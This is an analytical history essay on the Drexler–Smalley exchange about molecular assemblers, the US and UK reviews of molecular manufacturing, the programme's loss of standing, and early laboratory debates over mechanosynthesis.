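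Smalley then claimed, as a first point of agreement, that machines with Smalley fingers would never work. He thought the same argument ruled out larger building blocks, because a reactive molecule brings several atoms to the reaction and the machine would need even more fingers to control them. As Drexler pointed out in his next letter, this has the same weakness as the 2001 argument, because atoms that are already bonded need no fingers.

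Smalley's new argument started from Drexler's comparison with enzymes. If an assembler uses something like an enzyme, he wrote, "at least now it can do precise chemistry". But he asked where the enzymes would come from, how the machine would choose the right one, and how it would notice and replace a damaged one. He suspected that the machine would need a living cell inside it. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything chemically unstable in water. Living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. So Drexler had to choose between a water-based machine that could not make a radio or a laser and a dry one that depended on chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

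Water matters so much because its molecules have a slightly negative end and a slightly positive end. They crowd around any charged atom or group with the opposite end facing it, which lowers its energy. Chemists call this *solvation*. Many reactions separate positive from negative charge on the way from the starting molecules to the products, and solvation makes that affordable. The energy needed to pull two opposite charges of size e completely apart from a distance r is

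E = e² / (4π ε₀ ε_r r)

where ε₀ is a constant of nature and ε_r measures how much the surroundings weaken the attraction. In a vacuum ε_r is 1, and separating two such charges from half a nanometre takes about 112 times k_B T at room temperature. In water ε_r is about 80, and the cost falls to about 1.4 times k_B T. The figure for bulk water is only a rough guide at such short distances, but it explains why table salt falls apart in a glass of water and lasts indefinitely in a dry dish. Water also gives proteins their shape, because the oily parts of the chain fold inward, away from it.

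Smalley was therefore right that a designer who removes the water has to replace several of its functions. But solvation matters most for reactions that create or move charge. Pulling a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, the step of diamond mechanosynthesis that theorists had studied most, leaves no separated charges. Manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas, and organic chemists routinely exclude water from reactions it would spoil. Smalley would have done better to point out only that chemists lacked dry chemistry with an enzyme's precision.

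Smalley's list of materials also only partly supports his argument. Copper is stable in water, and factories routinely plate it from watery solutions. Aluminium and silicon fit his argument better, because the water breaks down before either will deposit. Still, his objection applies to the least defended step in Drexler's 1981 plan, the move from protein machines to machines made of stronger materials. If wet machines can make little beyond "rock, wood, flesh, and bone", as Smalley put it, someone has to explain which of their products could serve as parts for a dry machine.

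### Enzymes without water

Smalley's premise that enzymes work only in water was wrong, and chemists had known this for almost twenty years. On the day the exchange appeared, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a supporter of Drexler, pointed out the error in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003), citing a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov. They had found that a fat-splitting enzyme from pig pancreas kept working in an organic solvent with almost no water, even at 100°C. Kurzweil added that some enzymes act on vapours, with no liquid present. This also counts against Smalley's last letter, in which he insisted that any enzyme-like system would need a liquid medium.

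In *Smalley, Drexler and the monster in Lake Michigan*, a mailing-list post written a week later, Finney (2003) thought this did little to weaken Smalley's larger point. He wrote that ribosomes do not work without water and that the chemistry of water dominates nearly everything about proteins. The dried enzymes support him to some extent, because cells made and folded them in water before chemists dried them, and they still act only on the kind of bond they evolved to handle. The experiments show that a precisely shaped pocket can guide a reaction with almost no water around it, but not that anyone can design such pockets for building diamond or silicon.

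Finney also disliked how Drexler's side reported the exchange. The Foresight Institute announced that Smalley "now agrees" that assemblers could use something like enzymes or ribosomes for precise chemistry. Finney replied that Smalley had granted this only to show that such machines would share the limits of enzymes. Finney was right about Smalley's purpose, but Smalley did concede the point, and in doing so he returned to his 1997 position.

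### Drexler's machine-phase chemistry

Smalley ended his letter with "Please tell us about this new chemistry." Drexler's September reply is mostly about factories. His nanofactories would contain no enzymes, no living cells and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Computers would control them, conveyors would carry the parts, and spare units would replace broken ones. This design deals with several of Smalley's questions. Repair, for example, is hard for a lone nanobot with a cell inside it but routine for a factory with a thousand machines doing the same job.

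Drexler discussed the chemistry only briefly. He used "machine-phase chemistry" to mean mechanosynthesis, which he wrote prevents most side reactions by keeping other molecules away. He added that holding two reactants together in the right orientation speeds up the reaction, because they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second and each vibration is another chance to react. He proposed replacing water with chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site, which would provide "tailored environments that reproduce familiar effects of solvation and catalysis".

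Finney, who had read *Nanosystems*, tried to work out what this meant. The book is famous for its robot arm, but the arm does no chemistry in the factory the book describes. Belts about four nanometres wide carry molecular fragments on tiny pallets. In each mill, two belts run past each other and press their pallets together, transferring one or more atoms from one fragment to the other. Further mills join the pieces into larger ones, and arms take over only when the blocks are about a micrometre across. A designer could line each pallet with a chosen pattern of charges, so that two pallets would enclose the reactants much as an enzyme's pocket does. An arm with a narrow tip could hardly do this. Finney concluded that Drexler had perhaps moved away from arms because of the problems Smalley was raising, but he was not sure he had understood Drexler correctly. "Why should I have to guess?"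 he asked. "And why should Smalley?"

Drexler's strongest technical claim was that machine-phase reactions could run at megahertz rates, about a million steps a second, with the reliability of digital switching. He based it on transition-state theory, which estimates how often a reaction happens from the energy barrier it has to cross:

k = (k_B T / h) exp(−ΔG‡ / k_B T)

Here k is the number of reactions per second, h is Planck's constant and ΔG‡ is the height of the barrier. The first factor is about six trillion per second at room temperature and can be thought of as the rate of attempts. The exponential is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

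A megahertz machine has about a microsecond for each step. For the intended reaction to fail no more than once in a trillion steps, its barrier can be at most about 12 k_B T. For a particular wrong reaction to happen no more than once in a trillion steps, its barrier must be at least about 43 k_B T. The difference is about 31 k_B T, slightly more than the gap in bond strength that a tool needs to release its fragment equally reliably.

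A designer needs a gap of that size at every step of every construction sequence. Drexler addressed this requirement with the phrase "suitably chosen reactants" and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the analysis, which he said had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". The only specific reaction in the feature is the calculated twist-and-pull method for depositing carbon, which appears in a picture caption. Smalley did not comment on it.

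Drexler also named materials that existing chemistry can make, including metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, and wrote that positional control would let a machine combine them in precise arrangements. Most of those materials come from hot vapours, melts or solutions, where huge numbers of atoms settle without guidance. Placing the same atoms at a chosen site, one fragment at a time, is a substantial further step. To get there from existing chemistry, he repeated his old two-stage plan in a modern form, starting with molecular machines in solution, then gaining partial control over synthesis, and then building better machines. He did not say what the solution-phase machines would make the next ones from, the gap Smalley had exposed with his list of materials.

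### The reaction coordinate and the short list

Smalley opened his last letter by complaining that Drexler had stopped discussing real chemistry and gone back to his "mechanical world". He argued that a robot arm controls too little, because reactants have to follow a particular *reaction coordinate* through "a many-dimensional hyperspace".

Suppose ten atoms take part in a reaction. Each can move in three directions, so describing an arrangement of them takes thirty numbers. Every arrangement has an energy, which chemists think of as height in a landscape with thirty horizontal directions instead of two. Stable molecules correspond to valleys, and the easiest route from one valley to another crosses a pass. The pass is the *transition state*, its height above the first valley is the barrier, and the reaction coordinate measures progress along the route. A rigid tool sets at most six numbers,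 three for its position and three for its orientation. In Smalley's view, the remaining freedom means the atoms can end up in the wrong valley, so pushing molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one.

Richard Jones of the Soft Machines blog was as doubtful as Smalley about diamondoid machinery. But in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, he wrote that Smalley's reasoning would make ordinary chemistry impossible too. Reactions in a flask happen without anyone guiding the atoms through the many-dimensional space of their possible arrangements. This works because the energy landscape is usually simple, with a low barrier between reactants and products and other barriers so high that thermal motion almost never carries the atoms over them. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other leaves the atoms fewer ways to move, so it should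 make the intended reaction easier to achieve.

This answers Smalley's general argument, and I can't see how he could have rescued it without giving up flasks as well.

Jones limited his claim, though, to sensible starting materials and products. A chemist with a flask can give up on a molecule that is hard to make, but the designer of an assembler needs an easy route to each stage of a planned structure, on a surface that changes with every step.

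Jones also described an experiment that he thought Smalley's argument would have ruled out. Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to make biphenyl, a molecule of two linked carbon rings, from two molecules of iodobenzene. They used the tip to prepare the reactants, push them together and join them. Jones cautioned that the surface was at 20 degrees above absolute zero, which kept the molecules from drifting, and that the tip had to inject electrons to change the chemical state of the reactants. The experiment therefore did not show precise chemistry done by simple mechanical motion alone, which Smalley had denied was possible.

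Smalley's better argument was about how many reactions would work. Drexler had said that if a set of conditions gives the wrong product, a designer should choose other conditions or another target. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and targets that work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list". This is much more modest than his 2001 claim. Smalley was conceding that some mechanosynthesis will work, and chemists can test his new claim by trying reactions.

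An assembler might still be possible with a short list of reactions, since a ribosome forms only one kind of bond and an assembler needs only the reactions that make its own parts. Ralph Merkle had proposed a set of reactions for a hydrocarbon assembler in 1997, so Drexler could have answered with a candidate list and let Smalley criticize it. In his letter, Drexler mentioned only that Merkle and others had explored such reactions by computer.

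### Impossible, not shown possible, not practical

Smalley claimed that assemblers were impossible but did not show this. His hyperspace argument would also rule out chemistry in flasks, and his argument about water starts from a false statement about enzymes. Near the end, he wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler "implicitly" agreed that the idea could not work. That does not follow, because an idea can be feasible before anyone has worked out how to carry it out.

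Smalley did establish that Drexler had not shown assemblers to be possible, at least not in these letters. Even Kurzweil, who thought Drexler had won, conceded that nobody had yet fully specified the design of an assembler. Steven Edwards made the same point in his 2006 book *The Nanotech Pioneers*. He noted that *Nanosystems* gives the manipulator arm four million atoms but does not say which atoms they are or how anyone would put them together. Drexler showed less than his confident letters suggested. He showed that assemblers do not need the fingers Smalley had attacked, and he gave physical reasons to think well-chosen reactions could be reliable.

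Smalley and Drexler said little about whether assemblers would be practical. A machine can be possible and still cost too much, take a century to develop or lose out to an easier method. Jones held roughly this view. He expected the programme of *Nanosystems* to be far harder than its supporters thought and other approaches to be more fruitful. Drexler's remark that the goal would need a coordinated engineering effort, and could not come from uncoordinated science projects, gives some support to Jones's view of the difficulty.

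### Frightened children and federal money

The quarrel was also about what the public should hear. Smalley closed his last letter by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston. The students had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he read the best thirty. Almost half of those thirty students took it for granted that someone could build nanobots that copy themselves, and most feared for their future once such machines began to spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help him reassure the children.

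Drexler thought that reassurance of this kind would backfire, because false claims of impossibility would eventually fail and expose researchers to a backlash. In a press statement that The Kurzweil Library printed, he accused Smalley of "issuing false denials" for years to calm the public. He had argued since 1986 that the dangers of advanced nanotechnology were a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first, and he now wrote that neglecting it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". This argument depends on assemblers being feasible, so it could not persuade anyone who accepted Smalley's chemistry. But it did support the request he made in both letters for an independent scientific review, which would have been useful whoever was right.

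Smalley and Drexler were discussing different machines. Smalley used the word "nanobot" a dozen times in his two letters, and Drexler used it once, to reject it. When the *New York Times* described the dispute as being over whether anyone could build a nanobot, Drexler wrote to the paper that nanobots "play no role" in molecular manufacturing. Drexler (2003), in *Nanobots, Real or Imagined*, complained that the editors had cut a key quotation from his letter and altered its last sentence. His objection to the word "nanobot" was fair for his current design, but the students' fears came from a picture that *Engines of Creation* had made famous, and Smalley said he was arguing against that book.

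Several commentators thought that money explained which side the authorities took. The journalist Howard Lovy said he was not qualified to judge the science, but in *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) he argued that government and business had embraced Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying its merits. The law professor Lawrence Lessig made a similar charge in his *Wired* article *Stamping Out Good Science* (2004). He argued that the scientific establishment hoped to keep receiving billions of dollars for ordinary research if the public regarded dangerous nanotechnology as science fiction. By then Congress had passed a nanotechnology law that disappointed Drexler's supporters.

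### How others judged the exchange

Readers disagreed about who had won. Finney thought that people who did not already support nanotechnology believed Smalley had won, and he quoted online comments on an article by the economist Brad DeLong, one of which called Drexler "a snake oil salesman". A class at the University of Pennsylvania studied the letters and sided overwhelmingly with Drexler. So did Kurzweil, who found Smalley's last letter "short on specifics and science" and compared him to people who say that whatever does not exist today never will. Kurzweil predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, but more than halfway through that decade it is not. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and society, wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since *Nanosystems*. That may have been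 true, but Drexler still had to make the case in favour.

Others disliked the tone. The *New York Times* compared the exchange to a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which two newsreaders insult each other under cover of political debate. David Berube, in his 2006 book *Nano-Hype*, described "two people talking over each other". James Von Ehr, founder of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, thought that Drexler had not helped himself by fighting with a Nobel laureate. Edwards doubted that the exchange mattered much beyond the participants, and called it "mainly an entertaining academic diversion" for most people in the field.

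The magazine printed eight letters from readers on 26 January 2004 as *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). By Merkle's count, which the Foresight Institute published, five supported molecular manufacturing, one opposed it and two seemed sceptical. Merkle was not neutral, and eight readers who felt strongly enough to write are not a representative sample of chemists. One reader asked whether molecular manufacturing would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total disorder of an isolated system does not decrease. It would not, because a machine can create order in its product as long as it creates more disorder elsewhere, usually by giving off heat.

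Drexler made much the same point in another letter to the magazine in June. He wrote that the thermodynamic argument would count equally against crystals and living things. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints the letter. Drexler also said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the core of Smalley's new argument, "that water is essential to controlled chemical synthesis". This wording is a little unfair, since Smalley had tied water to enzymes and had allowed, in his last letter, that an unknown enzyme might use another liquid. But it was reasonable for Drexler to ask for criticism of specific published designs, which he offered to answer. The two had no further exchange before Smalley died in October 2005.

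Scholars of science have been more interested in why the two men failed to engage with each other than in which of them was right. The philosopher Otávio Bueno argued in 2004 that they disagreed about the goals and methods of nanotechnology, and even about what an assembler is, so neither could accept the other's standard for a good answer. The letters support his argument, since Smalley asked for a chemical reaction and Drexler responded by describing a factory.

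The historian Cyrus Mody (2004) argues in *Small, but Determined* that nanotechnology as a whole relies on unusual forms of technological determinism because of its roots in futurism. Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. Drexler's letters are a good example. He appealed to Feynman for the origin of his programme, compared his theoretical studies to those that preceded Sputnik and the atomic bomb, and warned that any country holding back would fall behind. In all three appeals he assumed that the machines could work, which was the point in dispute.

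In a 2011 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin argued that publications like *Chemical & Engineering News*, which sit between research journals and the general press, helped create the controversy by reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions. A point-counterpoint between a famous chemist and a famous futurist left out views like those of Jones, who rejected Smalley's argument but also doubted Drexler's machines.

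## Official reviews and the loss of scientific standing, 2003 to 2026

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing in both of his 2003 letters. The US House of Representatives had voted in May 2003 to order one, but Congress had dropped it by December. Two national academies looked at parts of the question over the next three years. Neither found that assemblers were impossible, but Drexler's programme still lost ground with scientists and governments.

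Laws, budgets and official reviews give the best evidence of how much standing Drexler's programme lost, because scientists' scorn is hard to measure. The chemist Julius Rebek told *Scientific American* in 2004 that the programme was "not science – it's show business", as the science writer Philip Ball recalls in a 2025 essay for Aeon. Rebek was eminent, but his remark doesn't show how many others agreed with him. It is also unclear whether chemists had ever thought much of the programme. In the 1990s it had more standing with politicians, investors and occasional admirers such as Smalley.

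### The study that Congress dropped

The House bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), called for a study of molecular manufacturing within three years. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, was to examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the study would estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. A second study, due within six years, would cover the safety of self-replicating machines, "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

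Drexler's circle had some access to Congress. Representative Brad Sherman of California told the House that he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference, where he talked at length with Drexler and met people from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. The House passed the bill that day by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. Few of the 405 were voting on assemblers, since the study was one clause in a bill that authorised about $2.4 billion over three years, and most speakers talked about jobs and a trillion-dollar market.

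The House bill called for a study of the feasibility of making materials and devices at the molecular scale, which it called molecular manufacturing, without specifying a method. It also requested a list of barriers, a timetable and a research agenda. The Senate bill had no such study and would have set up two research centres instead, as the American Institute of Physics noted when it compared the two versions. President Bush signed the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, on 3 December 2003, two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It ordered a one-time study of the feasibility of making such materials and devices by "molecular self-assembly", and dropped the House's other requests.

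In self-assembly, molecules jostle into an ordered structure without a machine to place them. This happens whenever water freezes, so a study of whether self-assembly is feasible had little point. Paul Holister, who edited a nanotechnology newsletter, compared the study to one of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. He had first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. Rawstern (2003), *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, includes his comments among many others.

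Holister soon learned that the wording was deliberate. Nathan Tinker of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, told the journalist Howard Lovy what had happened, and Lovy published the account in *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). In the autumn of 2003 the Alliance's leaders told Senator John McCain's staff that the House's study was a problem. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a demonstrable market within about 15 years. Tinker also asked what anyone would learn from a $5 million study that, he said, could only collect Drexler's writings and some conference papers about things nobody had done. He was right that experiments were scarce, but a study could have identified the missing ones.

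In its newsletter, the Alliance celebrated the absence of a study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing", but its executive director, Mark Modzelewski, publicly ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed it. Tinker's account and the newsletter are good evidence that the Alliance lobbied against the study, but weaker evidence that the lobbying decided the matter. The Senate had never voted for the study, so negotiators had to choose between two texts, and neither source explains their choice.

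The law still ordered a study of how to responsibly handle "self-replicating nanoscale machines", including their release into nature, even though Congress had deleted the question of whether anyone could build them. It also required the programme to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

### The British report of 2004

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society (the national academy of science) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology as a whole. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, whose report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, appeared on 29 July 2004.

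The working group dealt with self-replicating machines mainly in an annex on grey goo. It had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such mechanical nanomachines were possible, and it found no reason to think anyone would develop them in the foreseeable future. It called for urgent research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to control people's exposure to them. It did not recommend experiments on mechanosynthesis.

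This is a forecast and a judgement about published evidence, not a finding that the machines cannot exist. It also concerns self-replicating robots, which Drexler had by then dropped from his plans in favour of factories. It was a fair description of the literature on whole machines, since nobody had published a complete design for one, but it would have been unfair to the work on single reactions. In 1998, for example, Merkle and a colleague had published calculations for placing carbon atoms on diamond in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

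### *A Matter of Size*

The National Research Council, the operating arm of the national academies, conducted the American study. The statement of task repeated Congress's clause about self-assembly. The committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

The committee quickly answered the official question. It found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, since manufacturers already used it for both. It then chose to take up a broader question that Congress had not asked, whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision. This was close to what the House had originally wanted to know.

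Self-assembly alone will not produce very complex things, the committee explained, because it has no way to correct errors. If each of N parts has a small probability ε of going wrong, the share of products with no errors is

Y = (1 − ε)^N ≈ exp(−Nε)

With one error per million parts, a product of a million parts has about a 37 per cent chance of being perfect, and a product of ten million parts has about a one in 22,000 chance. Factories and cells get around this by sorting and purifying components between stages and by restricting how parts can move. Drexler's positional control is an extreme way of restricting movement, so this part of the analysis supports his general approach over plain self-assembly.

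The committee also saw "no fundamental physical barrier" to patterning surfaces at the scale of atoms, based on slow and difficult experiments with scanning probes. Chip makers were then producing features about 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if they kept halving the size every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. It warned that economics could end the trend much earlier, and that silicon transistors would stop working before then.

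The committee was more doubtful about Drexler's factories. To make large objects cheaply, their machines would need to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy as heat. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments for all three used established science, but found them hard to evaluate because many of the underlying steps had not been demonstrated. It wrote that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

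*A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, concluded that the attainable range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of bottom-up manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to try.

The committee concluded only that the evidence was too thin to predict how assemblers would perform. To call them impossible, it would have needed a principle of physics or chemistry that rules out every design, which Smalley thought he had in 2001. The committee's conclusion is compatible with a machine that manages three reactions slowly, a factory that turns out laptops overnight, or complete failure. The notes to the chapter cite three of Drexler's works and nothing by Smalley.

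The committee placed Drexler's work in a tradition of visionary engineering. Its examples were Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and recent studies of space elevators, which would carry loads into orbit along a cable. Rockets have since reached space, but nobody has built a space elevator, so both Drexler's supporters and his critics can find a precedent in these examples.

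The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the abstract models. It also wanted some proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable whether or not the long-term goal was reached. It did not propose a budget or name an agency to fund the work. The Foresight Institute welcomed the recommendation in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. In a January 2010 blog post, reprinted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), Drexler called the review the most credible study of the subject to date. He thought the critical problem in acting on it was "not science, but institutions and focus".

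### Factories instead of replicators

Meanwhile, Drexler's side had been changing how it presented the programme. In 2004 Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in *Nanotechnology*. They argued that the economic benefits of replication don't require free-roaming replicators, because a desktop nanofactory could also copy itself, using prepared chemicals and instructions from an outside computer.

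A factory that copied itself once a day would have about a billion descendants after 30 days, as long as people kept supplying them. The growth would stop when the owner cut off the chemicals or the instructions, so accidental grey goo is very unlikely. To cause it, someone would have to design a machine that could live in the wild, which Phoenix and Drexler thought would be difficult and bring little benefit. They still proposed banning such machines.

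"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004) treats weapons as a greater concern than accidents, because people have ordinary motives to build them. A factory that obeys its instructions can still be used to do harm, so the paper reduces the danger of accidents but leaves the danger of misuse roughly where it was. Its preference for fixed machinery was also a smaller technical change than it looked, because *Nanosystems* had already favoured such machinery in 1992. The paper mainly corrected the impression readers had taken from *Engines of Creation*.

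In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a non-profit organisation that helps to run several US national laboratories, published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", which they defined as nanoscale systems that make atomically precise structures under programmed control. The definition covers ribosomes as well as the machines Drexler had proposed, and the roadmap discussed at length the proteins, DNA and scanning probes that laboratories already had.

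One of the working papers suggests how far the thinking had moved from grippers and arms. Randall (2007), in *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap*, describes ways to keep unwanted atoms out, using very pure ingredients in either a very pure solvent or an ultra-high vacuum. A surrogate atom or molecule can also cap each binding site and keep it from reacting until some process removes the cap. A machine could then control where a reaction happens by removing only certain caps, and random motion would deliver the new molecule. No tip would have to carry or release the molecule, so Smalley's sticky fingers objection would not apply at that step. Purity matters so much because an uncapped site accepts any molecule that fits.

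Randall, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex Labs, already used the term APM, for *atomically precise manufacturing*. Drexler adopted this name for the goal he had first called nanotechnology. In *Radical Abundance* (2013) he explained that the older word had come to cover almost any research on small structures, and that popular stories about nanobots had made the problem worse. He described APM as factory production, by analogy with digital electronics, and argued that existing molecular science was the route to it. Drexler also complained that federal leaders had used his vision to win support for their programme and then disowned that vision.

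The new name was more accurate because it describes the intended products without mentioning robots. The change of name added no evidence that the factories would work.

### Judgements from 2015 and 2025

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker with an interest in catastrophic risks, published a review of the risks from atomically precise manufacturing in 2015. The organisation considered it unsettled whether the technology was feasible and did not expect it soon. It took the possible consequences seriously, including cheaper weapons and better surveillance, and found that very few people were working on them. Open Philanthropy had no stake in the federal programme, and its position was close to the one the National Research Council had taken in 2006.

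Ball's judgement in Aeon is much harsher, and also harsher than his 1993 review of *Nanosystems*. He regards Drexler's nanotechnology as a chimera, comparable to the philosopher's stone. He classes it among "oneiric", or dreamlike, technologies, which "do not and quite probably cannot exist" but express a deep wish or fear. His other examples include perpetual motion, mind uploading and terraforming. He points out that neither the cures nor the grey goo arrived, and sees the same habits of thought in current hopes and fears about AI.

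Ball is right that the technology has not arrived, and that should lower confidence in the 1986 forecasts. But perpetual motion is a poor comparison, because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics and nobody has identified a law that a nanofactory would violate. Drexler's original range of ten to fifty years also runs until 2036. If Ball's "quite probably cannot" is a claim about chemistry, it needs a chemical argument, because forty years without a product is only indirect evidence.

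### Why the programme declined

Smalley's arguments are the most famous explanation, and Drexler gave them much of the blame. In the comments that Rawstern collected, Drexler wrote that Smalley's declaration of impossibility had left students without sponsors and forced some laboratories to hide their aims. He did not name any of them. Given Smalley's standing, officials very likely took his word seriously. But there is little sign that his reasoning persuaded careful reviewers, since the National Research Council reached a different conclusion without citing him. His 2003 letters cannot have influenced the wording of the law, because they appeared on 1 December, after the House had debated the final bill on 20 November.

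The evidence on control of funding is firmer. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* reports that none of the two dozen presentations at the federal initiative's 2003 conference discussed molecular nanotechnology, and that the initiative gave it no direct funding. The institute is an interested party, but The New Atlantis also wrote, while the National Research Council's review was still under way, that virtually all the federal money had gone to more mundane research. Politicians had meanwhile praised the grander vision. The New Atlantis reported in 2004 that Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke during the final debate of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Still, the lack of funding does not prove that anyone suppressed good proposals. Proof would require examples of strong applications that the agencies rejected because of their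 aim, and neither source gives any.

Others attributed the decline to public relations. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, an ally of Drexler, thought that companies found advanced nanotechnology "spooky" and feared a public reaction that would hurt their products. He allowed that the motive need not be sinister, because people used to stain-resistant trousers might panic less about later inventions. Smalley's worry about frightened children and Modzelewski's talk of "sci-fi notions" fit this account. The text of the law fits less well, because it still included the study of self-replicating machines, which anyone trying to keep frightening subjects from the public would have removed first. Tinker's stated reason, that the government should pay for research with a foreseeable market, explains the deletion at least as well.

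The remaining explanation is that the programme had too little to show. It is the best documented of the four for the years after 2006, because the National Research Council gave it as the reason it could not judge Drexler's claims. Defenders can reply that nobody gets results without money, which is fair for the early years. But other fields that Drexler had pointed to, such as protein design, grew on ordinary grants because each step produced something other scientists could use. A diamondoid factory has few intermediate products that anyone wants, and an incomplete set of tools for building diamond cannot produce any. This problem was inherent in the programme and would have made funding hard to win even from sympathetic officials.

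Lobbying and the initiative's priorities probably explain most of what happened in 2003, and Smalley's authority contributed more to that outcome than his chemical arguments did. The shortage of experiments explains more of why the programme did not recover.

Drexler's defenders conclude that the authorities sidelined the idea without refuting it. On the official record they are right, since neither academy refuted it and Congress cancelled the study where reviewers might have tried to. The Foresight Institute also argues that the technical literature has withstood years of scrutiny, so any major error would be well known by now. But it complains that sceptics ignore that literature, and if they do, few of the people most likely to find an error have been looking for one.

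## Laboratory work on mechanosynthesis, 2003 to 2026

Almost none of the experiments that the National Research Council wanted in 2006 had been done. Supporters of molecular manufacturing had published calculations, and since 2004 Philip Moriarty had been asking them how anyone would do the chemistry in a laboratory. Moriarty, of the University of Nottingham, moves single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, the family that includes the scanning tunnelling microscope. He was a more useful critic than Smalley because he examined particular tools and reactions and was willing to try them himself.

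### Moriarty's debate with Phoenix

In December 2004 Moriarty wrote an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. By late January the correspondence ran to 56 pages, and Richard Jones published it on his blog. Much of the letter concerns a tool for building diamond that Robert Freitas had proposed and described in The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond*. Its working end is a small cage-shaped molecule carrying two carbon atoms. A microscope cannot grip anything so small, so the molecule needs a handle. To make one, Freitas wanted to fix the molecule to a surface and grow diamond onto it from hot gas, so that the crystal would widen into an upside-down pyramid.

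Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into an inverted pyramid. Phoenix had cited an experiment in which diamond grew from seed molecules, but Moriarty pointed out that the experimenters reported no inverted pyramids. Jones concluded in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, on Soft Machines, that the pyramid would probably not form. Freitas also proposed pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule so that the two would bond. He called the resulting tool inferior because nobody could control where or at what angle the molecule attached.

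The fat-fingers objection came up again on the blog. One reaction in *Nanosystems* uses two tools at once. The first bonds to a carbon atom from the side to loosen its hydrogen, and the second pulls the hydrogen off from above. Hal Finney asked whether both tools would fit, since their targets are only a few tenths of a nanometre apart. Moriarty answered that the diamond tips people could make had rounded ends with a radius of about 30 nanometres, and that even a radius of one nanometre would be too large for the reaction. A commenter objected on Soft Machines that Drexler had described a mature technology, so a critic would have to show that nobody could ever make a narrow enough tool.

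The commenter was right that Moriarty had not shown this. But the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas ran with Ralph Merkle, also took the problem seriously. Its list of unsolved problems included making handles thin enough for several tools to get close to one site. Smalley's objection is therefore a real design problem, but only for reactions that need more than one tool.

Moriarty had also run into the sticky fingers problem in his own experiments. His group pushed buckyballs, the hollow carbon molecules that Smalley had helped to discover, across silicon at room temperature. He had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

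His broader complaint was that Drexler would not commit to a specific reaction. When Moriarty questioned the one with two tools, he reported, Drexler replied that there was nothing fundamental about it and that another would do. Jones pointed out that every reaction that fails also narrows the range of things the machine could build. The programme is hard to refute because a supporter can always propose another reaction, but doing so does not bring a working machine any closer.

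Moriarty suggested a seven-step test. Jones gave a simplified version of such a cycle on Soft Machines: uncap one site on a surface, fetch a building block, carry it to the site, bond it there and cap the site again. Moriarty's version required tips with different chemical ends and a way to reload a tip after use. He thought it far beyond anything laboratories could do in 2005 and considered the tips a bigger obstacle than the microscopes. In *Nanotechnology*, his introduction to the printed record of the Nottingham debate, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules "inspiring yet demonstrably valid". But he noted that nobody had yet mechanically removed a single hydrogen atom, the most basic step in *Nanosystems*, and that no experimental programme was trying to develop such steps.

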